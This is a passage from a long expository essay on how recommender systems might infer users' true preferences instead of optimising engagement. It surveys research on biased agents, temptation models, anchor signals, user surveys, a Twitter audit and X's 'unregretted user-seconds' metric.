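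The better comparison depends on whether there is a fact about where a person's goals end and her errors begin. If the brain stores goals separately from the processes it uses to pursue them, there is such a fact, and evidence other than behaviour might reveal it. If it doesn't, the division into planner and reward is partly the observer's choice, and the comparison with Hume fits much better. There does seem to be such a fact for everyday wants, such as wanting to know the price of the dollar. This is less convincing for what someone "really ultimately" wants, as in Armstrong's definition of clickbait, when her wants conflict.

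### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested how much a program can learn about what people want when it makes only weak assumptions about their errors. They simulated agents that moved around small grids where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to giving in to nearby rewards. A neural network had to learn both how the agents planned and what they wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the goals the network had inferred.

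| What the program assumed about the agent | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over agents |
|---|---|
| It is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| It is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Its planning is learnable from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Its planning is learnable, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% |
| Its planning is learnable, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Without an assumption connecting behaviour to goals, the program learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, even when it predicted their moves better. For perfectly rational agents on new grids, the version without this assumption predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, against 63.6% for the version that started by assuming near-rationality. A company that chooses a model of its users purely because it predicts clicks well could likewise misjudge what they want.

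The starting assumption in this experiment was fairly weak, since the program could move away from it as it saw more behaviour. However, the agents were simulated, and most came close to rational behaviour. The program that learned from known rewards had them for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples, whereas a platform has no comparable set of readers whose true wants it knows. Shah and colleagues also found that the neural network's imprecise planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planner with the right assumption achieved 98.1%.

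Any model of human error will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much small inaccuracies in the model distort the inferred goals. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved a pessimistic and an optimistic result. The pessimistic result is that when actions vary continuously, as in steering, the inferred goals can be badly wrong even if the person's true behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model. But they had to construct such a person artificially, by changing her behaviour at exactly the points in the data. The optimistic result assumes, roughly, that once an action has become less attractive as some reward rises, it doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. The expected error in the inferred goals is then at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model of human mistakes lowers this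 limit. Their experiments, which included real people playing a spacecraft-landing game, were consistent with the optimistic result.

This is encouraging if we already have a roughly correct model of how people err. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the right model would identify the true goals uniquely. Behaviour alone also can't show how far a model is from the truth, since a reversed planner with reversed goals fits equally well. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines that analysis with the problem of several reward functions fitting the same behaviour, and notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications.

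A biased person's goals can even be easier to infer than a rational person's, if the observer knows the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which reveals her preference, but only to an observer who knows she is an optimist.

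That knowledge can also harm her. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that match her preferences to some degree, such as its genre, and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. A system given both sets got her to finish about 77% of its videos, but left her worse off than if she had done something else, with an average score of about −2.4. A system that chose the video she would most enjoy got her to finish about 46%, and her score was around +3.

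These scores follow from the model's assumptions and aren't evidence about real viewers. Gorman and Armstrong also decided which five features counted as preferences, and behaviour can't supply that information. In their formula, both sets of features affect the chance of finishing a video in the same way. With the labels swapped, the model would fit the same viewing records equally well, but different videos would count as good for the viewer.

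## Models that separate temptation from value

In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation, the researchers decided which features of a video served the viewer and which exploited her. A real platform has no such list and can't derive one from behaviour alone, so any model that separates temptation from value has to include an assumption about what indicates value. Some models use the preferences of the side of a person that plans ahead, while others use a particular button, ratings or return visits.

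### A user with two selves

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) sorts economists' theories of why people choose things they don't want into three families. In the first, people give too much weight to the present, so someone who plans to watch a documentary on Friday picks a comedy when Friday comes. In the second, a forward-looking self and a short-sighted self compete for control. In the third, each option has a level of temptation as well as a value.

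Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, apply the two-self theory to a feed. They assume that the platform wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

The user sees one item at a time. If an item appeals to her impulsive self, she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, her reflective self decides. Four quantities determine what happens:

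- *v* is the average value of an item to her reflective self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever she would otherwise do in the same time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her reflective self wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to her impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Her session has two phases. Her reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that she would like to leave, but she stays until an item fails to appeal to her impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*. Therefore

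expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Her reflective self foresees all this, so she doesn't open the app if the net utility would be negative. The table shows an invented case with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness *p* | Items she wants | Extra items | Items viewed | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
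| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | none, because she stays away | 0 |

If a platform tried increasingly moreish content, the user's sessions would double in length, and then she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net utility of zero.

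Session length doesn't show which kind of content the platform has. If *p* were 0 and *q* were 8/9, she would also view nine items on average, but her net utility would be 9 instead of 1.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be better. Suppose *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. As *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, her net utility rises from 5 to 6 and her engagement from 5 items to 6. As *p* rises further, her engagement keeps growing, to more than 13 items, while her utility falls to zero. A platform that began with dull content would be right to optimize for engagement for a while, but it couldn't tell from session lengths when to stop.

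The number of recommendations on the screen also matters. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three thumbnails and 65% with ten. But more options give the reflective self a better choice, so the best number for the user isn't obvious. Kleinberg and colleagues find that maximising engagement usually leads to more options than are best for the user, though they also construct a case where it leads to fewer.

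All of these results depend on a decision about whose preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, so their formula gives no weight to the pleasure the impulsive self gets from the extra items. Suppose that at *p* = 0.8 each of the four extra items gave her pleasure worth 1.5. If that pleasure counted, those items would add 2 to her utility instead of subtracting 4, and the session would be worth 7, but her behaviour would be the same. Her decision to stay away at *p* = 0.9 shows only that the reflective self controls that decision, not that its preferences are the ones that should count.

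Favouring the reflective self is often reasonable. Someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and watched for two hours will usually agree that something went wrong. But people's reflective judgements can also be opinions they picked up from others. A man who grew up in a family that despised comics might read them online for an hour most evenings, laugh a lot, and think afterwards that he should have read history, although he can't say why. The model would count most of that hour as a loss, even though his reflective judgement may be mistaken.

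### Losses without temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if content chosen for engagement is worse for users than the best available content, it must be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less value per item. The second can happen even to someone with no impulsive self, such as a person who has to watch several long instructional videos when one short one would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

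Differences between users can make the loss large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a site shows two films per visit. Each popular film has a 60% chance of appealing to a visitor that evening and is worth 1 to anyone who watches it. An obscure film is worth 20 to one visitor in twenty, who always picks it. The others would get nothing from it and never pick it.

| Films shown | Visitors who watch something | Average value per visitor |
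|---|---|---|
| Two popular | 84% | 0.84 |
| One popular, one obscure | 62% | 1.57 |

A site that maximises engagement shows two popular films, and its visitors get only about half the value they could have had. The site could later increase both engagement and value if it offered an obscure film on the first visit as an experiment. Anyone who picked that film would reveal her taste, so from the second visit on the site could show obscure films to her and popular ones to everyone else, and engagement would be 84.8%. The experiment increases value from the first visit, but it lowers engagement by 22 percentage points on that visit and raises it by only 0.8 points on each later one, so it takes 28 more visits to make up the loss in engagement.

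Although no visitor in this example makes a mistake or gives in to temptation, the comparison depends on two premises that clicks can't establish. The first is that an obscure film is worth 20 to the people who love it. Clicks can't show this because a click on an obscure film looks the same as a click on a popular one. The second is that value should be added up across people, so that a large gain for a few outweighs more of the others finding nothing to watch that evening.

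### A button that reveals value

Milli and colleagues try to estimate from data how much each action reveals about value, so that nobody has to set the weights by hand. They treat value as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she doesn't. The system should then rank items by the probability that V = 1 given all her actions. To connect V to behaviour, they pick one action as an *anchor*, which they trust to indicate whether she values the item.

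For Twitter notifications, Milli and colleagues used the "See less often" button as the anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how one button can give meaning to all the other actions. Suppose users press the button on 5% of notifications and value half of all notifications. The presses all fall on the half they don't value, so users press it on 10% of those. Now suppose they press it on 4% of the notifications they clicked and on 0.5% of those they retweeted. Then

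probability not valued, given the action = share pressed after the action / share pressed when not valued

This gives 0.04/0.10 = 40% for clicked notifications and 0.005/0.10 = 5% for retweeted ones. A retweet is therefore much better evidence of value than a click, and nobody had to choose a weight for either.

The calculation is valid only if the action affects the button through value alone. On Twitter, clicking a notification made a press more likely whether or not the item was good, because people tended to open a notification before deciding that they wanted fewer like it. To deal with this, Milli and colleagues drew a network of which actions depend on which and proved that the data determine the hidden probabilities, given some further estimates, if the anchor (here, the button) meets three conditions. First, whatever else the user has done, her chance of pressing the button must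 depend on whether she values the item. Second, no other action may depend on the press. Third, once she has pressed the button, the probability that she values the item must not depend on the actions that led up to the press.

They fitted the model to three days of notification data. Their first version assumed that actions were related only through value, and it gave most actions impossible negative probabilities. The table compares the two later versions. The starting probability of value was 0.5.

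| Action | Without a link from opening to the button | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching the video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replying | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Without the link, watching a video counted as evidence that the user did *not* value it. Milli and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the cause. The link is a fact about how people use the button, but they knew to look for it because they already had a view of which actions indicate value. They also had to estimate how people treat notifications they value and ones they don't, so they assumed that people valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They describe this part of the method as heuristic.

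There is reason to doubt the figure for replies, given what X's former head of product later said about angry replies. People who enjoy a quarrel, or can't leave one alone, may rarely press the button to see less of it. The model uses that button as its evidence of dislike, so it would count their anger as value.

The anchor can also fail in the opposite direction. A smoker who wants to quit might press "See less often" on all notifications about quitting because they make him feel guilty. The assumption implies that he places no value on them, though he might say they were the most useful thing in the app.

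Milli and colleagues warn against using "favourite" as an anchor because people also favourite tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. They list five kinds of evidence for judging a measure of value, but concentrate on whether the actions relate to one another as expected. The others include studies of why people press the button, comparisons with survey answers, and checks on whether more users complain or leave once the platform ranks content by the measure.

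### Ratings against choices

Anwar and colleagues, who presented their model at the recommender-systems conference RecSys in 2025, give each item two numbers for each user. *Enrichment* is the item's inherent value to her, and *temptation* is its immediate appeal, which in their sense includes the appeal of things she is glad to have watched. Both numbers affect what she chooses and how she rates it, but in different proportions:

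choice score = *c* × enrichment + (1 − *c*) × temptation

rating score = *f* × enrichment + (1 − *f*) × temptation

They assume that *f* is larger than *c*, because rating something usually involves more thought than choosing it. In their simulations *c* is typically about 0.25 and *f* about 0.75. The table applies these weights to three invented items.

| Item | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
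|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Angry commentary | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

A platform sees only evidence of the last two columns, but with these weights it can calculate enrichment as (3 × rating score − choice score)/2. For the documentary, that gives (19.5 − 3.5)/2 = 8. An analyst who thought that choices reflected enrichment better than ratings do, and swapped the two weights, would get an enrichment of 2 for the documentary and 8 for the angry commentary from the same data. Which video is judged better for the viewer therefore depends on whether the analyst assumes that *f* exceeds *c*.

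Even a platform that knew how enriching each item was couldn't simply recommend the most enriching one, because the user might not watch it. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix and returned the DVD unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

The best recommendation thus depends on what else the user could be doing. Suppose her alternative is scrolling through bad news on another app, with an enrichment of 1 and a choice score of 4. If the site recommends only the documentary, she goes back to the bad news. If it recommends only the science show, she watches it and gets an enrichment of 5. If it also recommends the angry commentary, she picks that instead and gets only 2. Now suppose her alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 10 and a choice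 score of 3.25. She would choose any of the three videos over revising, so the site should recommend nothing.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy, even over many rounds, is to recommend the single item with the highest expected enrichment *consumed* each time, counting what the user gets from her alternative if she turns the item down. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything, including how enriching her life is when she isn't using the service, except which alternative she has at the moment. They suggest that in practice a platform could use short surveys to ask users how enriching their lives are off the service.

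Their method did better than ranking by clicks or by ratings, both with 1,000 simulated users and with data from the film-rating site MovieLens. The MovieLens dataset has 32 million ratings but doesn't record which films people were offered and passed over, so the researchers simulated the choices. They also assumed that temptation doesn't influence MovieLens ratings, and treated their own estimates as the truth when they compared the recommenders. The MovieLens test therefore shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold.

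Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic, arguing that every system has to decide which of a user's selves to serve. They suggest letting people choose at the start between it and an engagement-based feed, and predict that people, if they do have two selves, would always choose the enriching recommender. This assumes that the reflective self makes the choice. They also leave open what enrichment is, saying that it may be what users say they prefer, their long-term benefit, or something else they truly want to maximise. Stated preferences can differ from long-term benefit. For example, someone might give *Lawrence of Arabia* five stars because it is a classic, even though it bored her and did her no good.

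### Coming back as evidence of benefit

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) also distinguish engagement from utility in *System-2 Recommenders*, but they use whether people return as evidence of utility. They model visits with a *temporal point process*, which describes when events happen and how earlier events can make later ones more or less likely.

Such a model needs an assumption about timing to separate impulse from benefit, for instance that an impulse wears off within days while a real benefit brings people back for weeks. Suppose an angry video raises a viewer's expected visits by 0.4 the next day, and this effect halves every day. A documentary raises them by 0.1, but its effect takes ten days to halve. The angry video looks four times as good after one day, but in total it produces 0.8 extra visits and the documentary produces about 1.5. A platform with long enough records could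 estimate the fast and slow effects separately and rank by the slow one.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also links visits to utility. A user's rate of engagement rises if the value she gets from what she consumes exceeds a natural rate of decay, and falls if it doesn't. On its own, this would imply that good recommendations increase use without limit. The model therefore adds an interest level that drops with extended use, so even a platform that optimizes only for long-term engagement has a reason to suggest breaks.

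Return visits are probably better evidence of value than clicks, because someone who returns knows what the service is like. But compulsions also last. A man who checks his former wife's posts every night for two years, and dreads it each time, would contribute a very strong slow effect. People can also stop visiting because they benefited, as when a viewer has fixed her tap and no longer needs repair videos. The timing of visits separates short-lived motives from lasting ones, but it can't justify calling the lasting ones "value".

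### A recommender that stays silent

In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) study recommendations for places to go after work, where, as in a feed, the best recommendation may be none. A bad suggestion wastes more time here than in a feed, since someone who crosses the city for a disappointing restaurant loses the evening. They define the net utility of an outing as its benefit minus the cost of getting there, plus a random term, and compare two rules for when the system should make a suggestion.

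The first rule allows a recommendation only if the probability that it leaves the user no worse off is at least some threshold. The second allows it only if her expected *regret*, the gap between the suggested outing and the best one available to her, is below a limit. If nothing passes, the system makes no recommendation and she decides for herself.

In an artificial city, Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers with different personalities and ways of deciding. The "oracle" is an imaginary recommender that knows each traveller's true preferences.

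| Recommender | Mean net utility per trip | Trips with a net loss | Travellers worse off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| At least 60% sure of no loss | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Limited expected regret | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Oracle | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The standard recommender left 43.8% of travellers worse off, nearly as many as it helped. The regret rule reduced the number harmed by about a fifth and closed about half the gap between the standard recommender and the oracle. The paper's text describes both improvements as somewhat larger than its tables support. Even the oracle harmed more than a quarter of travellers, because it did not account for traffic or where they would have gone on their own.

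These figures describe simulated people whose welfare the researchers defined, so they show how the rules behave, not whether real travellers would benefit. The model treats travel only as a drawback, which is wrong for someone who enjoys the drive. Choosing the threshold also involves a judgement about risk. Suppose a concert has a 55% chance of being worth 10 to someone and a 45% chance of leaving her worse off by 1, while a nearby café has a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of leaving her worse off by 1. With a 60% threshold, the system can suggest the café but not the concert, though the concert is worth about six times as much on average. Somebody has to decide whether protecting her from a small loss justifies ruling out the concert. In the simulation, the recommender made no suggestions at thresholds of 90% or more.

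### Which assumptions can be tested

| What the model trusts | A user it misjudges | Evidence that could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The reflective self | The man ashamed of his comics | Years later he is glad of those evenings |
| The "See less often" button | The smoker who wants to quit | In interviews, people report pressing it on things they value |
| Ratings more than choices | The viewer who gives a dull classic five stars | Her private ratings differ from her public ones |
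| Lasting return visits | The man who checks his former wife's posts | Frequent visitors wish they could stop |

A defender of these models can reply that every ranking method relies on assumptions, and that writing them down is progress. A weight of 0.5 on a like also reflects some view of what likes are worth, but outsiders can only guess what that view is. Milli and colleagues state in one line that nobody presses the button on something they value, so anyone can think of a counterexample or ask users. This is a good reply, because many of the assumptions are about psychology and have consequences that a platform can check.

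Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several such checks. A platform can insert a pause into the feed. Users who still want more will mostly carry on, while those who were staying only on impulse will often leave, so many departures right after a pause suggest moreish content. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The platform can survey people after sessions of different lengths, because in the model, when *p* is greater than *q*, utility falls once sessions pass a certain length. It can also count how many people visit at all, since very moreish content lengthens visits but drives some people away. Kleinberg and colleagues add that these inferences need some prior idea of how a pause or autoplay affects people, which the data alone can't provide.

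Such checks can support the claim that two processes are at work in a user, but they can't show which one the platform should serve. Suppose the comics reader reaches a pause after twenty minutes, remembers his family's opinion and closes the app. The platform may be right to infer that he had been reading on impulse. But if it then removes comics from his feed, it also assumes that his second thoughts were better than his first. If it asks him at that moment, the answer will come from the same reflective self whose authority is in doubt.

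## Satisfaction, regret and considered preference

Despite this difficulty, asking people what they want is still the most common proposal for relying less on clicks, and many large platforms already do it. The answers depend on what the platforms ask and when, because people can approve of an evening's viewing in one sense and disapprove in another.

### Four ways to approve of an evening

*Momentary satisfaction* is how much a viewer likes an item while watching it or just afterwards. *Regret* is the viewer's later wish to have spent the time differently. A *second-order desire* is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to want less television. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea well known, and his standard example is an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. A *considered preference* is what the viewer would want, or endorse wanting, after informed reflection.

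An invented evening shows how these can come apart. A woman watches four videos:

- A documentary about a famine upsets her, but she is glad afterwards that she saw it.
- She enjoys a series about home renovation. The next morning she blames it for her headache, which is really the start of a cold.
- Some comedy sketches make her laugh and she doesn't regret them, but she wishes she were someone who preferred novels. If she thought about it, she would realise that she got this wish from a snobbish teacher, and would drop it.
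- A cheerful video recommends an investment fund. She likes it and is pleased to be taking an interest in money. She doesn't know that the fund pays the presenter.

| Video | Satisfied at the time | Free of regret the next day | Wants to want it | Would endorse it if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine documentary | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Home renovation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Comedy sketches | yes | yes | no | yes |
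| Investment fund | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of these columns, used alone, would lead a feed to drop a different video. The platform could ask her about the first three, but it can't ask about the fourth, because her answer depends on things she doesn't know. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, quote a definition of a good outcome that comes close to considered preference: one that the chooser is or would be happy with, looking back, once she has the most relevant knowledge and experience. Somebody has to decide which knowledge is relevant. Knowing about the presenter's payment surely is, but it is less clear whether she should also consider everything else she could have done with the hour.

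### From a few answers to everyone's feed

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items.

The platform first picks a small random share of views and asks a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" Engineers then train a model on the answers, much as they would train one to predict likes. The model estimates how every user would answer about every candidate post, including users who have never seen a survey. This estimate then joins the ranking formula:

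score = weighted engagement predictions + *w* × predicted survey answer

As with the two dentist headlines, someone has to choose *w*.

The estimates are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. If both follow a bell curve, a model this accurate will pick the post that gets the better answer from a random pair about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That can still improve a feed over thousands of posts, but a single prediction is weak evidence of what one person thinks of one video. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some topics or users than for others.

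Surveys have an advantage over buttons such as "see less", because a small minority of users produces most of the clicks and button presses, whereas a platform can survey users at random. But the platform can't control who answers. Suppose 1,000 people watch an angry commentary and 300 of them are satisfied. If one in ten of the satisfied viewers answers the survey, but only one in fifty of the others, the platform gets 30 favourable answers and 14 unfavourable ones, and concludes that 68% of viewers were satisfied instead of 30%. Surveying ten times as many people would give the same 68%. The platform can correct for different response rates among groups it can identify, such as age groups, but not among satisfied and dissatisfied viewers who otherwise look alike.

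Relying on settings instead of surveys creates a different problem, because on most platforms only a few per cent of users use the ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. According to internal Meta documents quoted in a court case, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The default made such a difference that neither figure measures how many people would rather not see the counts.

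### Wording and timing

Workshop participants had often found large differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and between answers about whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry. Most people answer 4 or 5 on five-point scales, so YouTube has offered a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three positive options in between.

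A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. The company can then say that users decided what to demote, even though its staff chose the question.

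People's judgements also depend on when they are asked, as with the misleading headline about tap water. The woman who blamed the renovation series for her headache might approve of it again a week later, once she knows she had a cold. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether to count the latest answer or some average over the past day, week or year. Some platforms ask about the previous session at the start of the next one. This gives people time to reflect, but it misses anyone who regretted the session so much that they never came back.

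### What changes when platforms use the answers

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of users' "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, which cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models also correlated with users staying in the long run, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

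Two experiments with quality ratings, which score an item the same for every viewer, suggest why short tests can mislead. Facebook removed some of these ratings from the ranking for a random group of users, and the largest effects came from removing the penalties on clickbait and on pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. These results support the commercial case against clickbait, but both experiments measured activity, so they don't show what users thought of their feeds.

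Satisfaction with a whole service is much harder to change than answers about single posts. Facebook's 2018 move to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and other measures of satisfaction with the feed changed little or not at all. Ranking may matter less to people than its critics think, but these experiments can't show what would happen if publishers adapted too, because they change the feed for only some users while publishers keep writing for everyone else's feed.

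### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* gives the most detailed public comparison of what a feed shows with what its users say they want. Smitha Milli, who also led the Twitter notifications study, and five other researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that nobody saw them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, to separate the algorithm's effect from people's choices of whom to follow.

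Participants then saw the tweets from both sets in random order, without knowing which set each tweet came from. For every tweet, they reported the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other side and how the tweet made them feel about that side.

The table gives the algorithm's effect compared with the newest-first list, in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers typically vary.

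| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The researchers had predicted that the algorithm's selection would make people happier and less angry, since a pleasant feed should bring them back. It made readers slightly happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

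The last row is the most relevant to satisfaction. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so the audit doesn't show that ranking by engagement ignores what people say they want. But they preferred the newest-first list for political tweets. The overall preference also looks small compared with the algorithm's effect on use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running test in which users without the algorithm viewed about 38% fewer tweets a day.

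Participants answered the survey question seconds after reading each tweet, and the researchers paid them to rate about twenty tweets in a row. Their answers are probably closer to momentary satisfaction than to considered preference. A reader may say no to a tweet about a war because it upset her, and still think she ought to follow news of the war.

The researchers next built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets she most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty she had rated. This feed was less partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection, with less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

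One variant broke ties between tweets a reader wanted equally by ranking the hostile ones last. It greatly reduced hostile material without showing people more tweets from their own side. The result is promising, but the tie-breaking rule rests on the researchers' view that hostility is bad for public debate, not on anything readers said they wanted.

This third feed also had better information than a platform could have, because it used people's actual answers. A platform would have to predict them, and the correlation between predicted and actual answers may be as low as 0.2. But a platform could choose from thousands of tweets, and might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit covers a single moment, before tweet authors could adapt to a new ranking.

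### "Unregretted user-seconds"

X has announced an aim that seems to combine engagement with regret. Gizmodo reported that, in the months after he bought Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk told advertisers the platform was optimising for "total user minutes, unregretted". Gogarty and Seavey (2023) complained that it was unclear what the metric was or how anyone measured it, in *Elon Musk promised to “optimize unregretted user-minutes” on Twitter*, written for the campaign group Media Matters.

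Musk's later statements did little to clarify this. In January 2024 he celebrated X's growth with a chart of total seconds, which showed a seven-day average of 360.7 billion (Robison, 2024, *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*). Social Media Today reported that a year later he wrote that negative posts increased user time "but not unregretted user time", so he does regard the two as different.

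Musk came closest to defining unregretted user-seconds in December 2024, in a post quoted in LifeSiteNews' *Elon Musk announces X algorithm change to combat 'negativity'*. He reminded users that the algorithm was meant to maximise this measure, and warned that an account would lose reach if far more "credible, verified subscriber accounts" muted or blocked it than liked its posts. Blocks may be some evidence of regret, but people also block those who win arguments against them. The rule would also treat paying subscribers' reactions as evidence of what everyone else regrets.

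The phrase leaves open how to count the time that people do regret, and the company would have to decide this even if it could measure regret perfectly. Suppose one feed holds a user for 60 minutes, half of which she regrets, and another holds her for 20 minutes, none of which she regrets. If the company leaves out regretted time, the first feed scores higher, by 30 minutes to 20. If it subtracts regretted minutes from the rest, the second scores higher, by 20 to 0. The second feed comes out ahead whenever the penalty for a regretted minute is more than a third of the credit for a minute she doesn't regret.

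The weights that X published in August 2026 make a similar trade-off. One extra percentage point in the predicted chance that a viewer taps "not interested" lowers a post's score by 0.43, which cancels out about 108 seconds of predicted viewing. This penalises posts that annoy people immediately, but it doesn't capture later regret, because someone who happily watches until two in the morning and regrets it the next day doesn't tap "not interested" while watching.

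In June 2026 Musk said that X needed "a complete overhaul of the algorithm", according to Roboin's *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that in October he announced one new model that better predicts how long people will view a post and another that finds posts people read to the end. Musk again posted a chart with the announcement, showing "user active seconds". He did not explain in any of these statements how X would find out what people regret.

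### A fictional company looks for a metric

Lyngs and colleagues explore the same problem through a dialogue at an invented company, Gamaface, whose software suggests what three billion people should do next. Its chief executive asks for a single metric for giving users what they really want. A libertarian engineer, a user researcher and an ethicist make four proposals between them.

| Metric | How the company would collect it | Objection |
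|---|---|---|
| Engagement with options people endorse | Watch what users do, and sometimes ask whether it is what they most want to be doing | People often regret what they wanted at the time |
| Least regret | Users review a timeline of their activities and rate how well each fits their ideal self | It overrides what people want now, and people may regret the wrong things |
| The judgement of wiser users | Guide young users by what similar but more experienced people endorsed and didn't regret | What suits most people may not suit this person |
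| Expert guidance | Follow research on what makes people miserable, and let users pick a philosophy or religion for the rest | Outsiders don't know what is best for someone else |

The ethicist's objection to regret applies even to honest and careful answers. Someone who regrets becoming a lawyer might have regretted becoming a painter even more, and a person may have no regrets because she doesn't know what she missed. People who feel regret are comparing the life they had with one they can only imagine, so a platform that minimises regret depends on how well they imagine it.

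The last two metrics try to make up for what one person can't know. Earlier in the dialogue, the engineer objects to averages by asking whether the company should nudge everyone to marry because married people are happier on average. The company could reply that it would use only people similar to the user, but it would then have to decide which similarities matter, such as age, income or religion. Letting users choose their own experts addresses the complaint about outsiders, but it makes the guidance depend on a stated preference again. Lyngs and colleagues recall an attempt from the 1960s to look past what users literally ask for. Warren Teitelman wrote software that corrected programmers' errors under the motto "Do What I Mean", and critics said it did what Teitelman would have meant.

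Lyngs and colleagues think that every metric includes assumptions about human nature and the good life, but that counting clicks or minutes is clearly worse than the alternatives. They suggest letting users choose between methods. This seems reasonable for people who would make the choice, though few users use the controls they already have.

### Wanting to want

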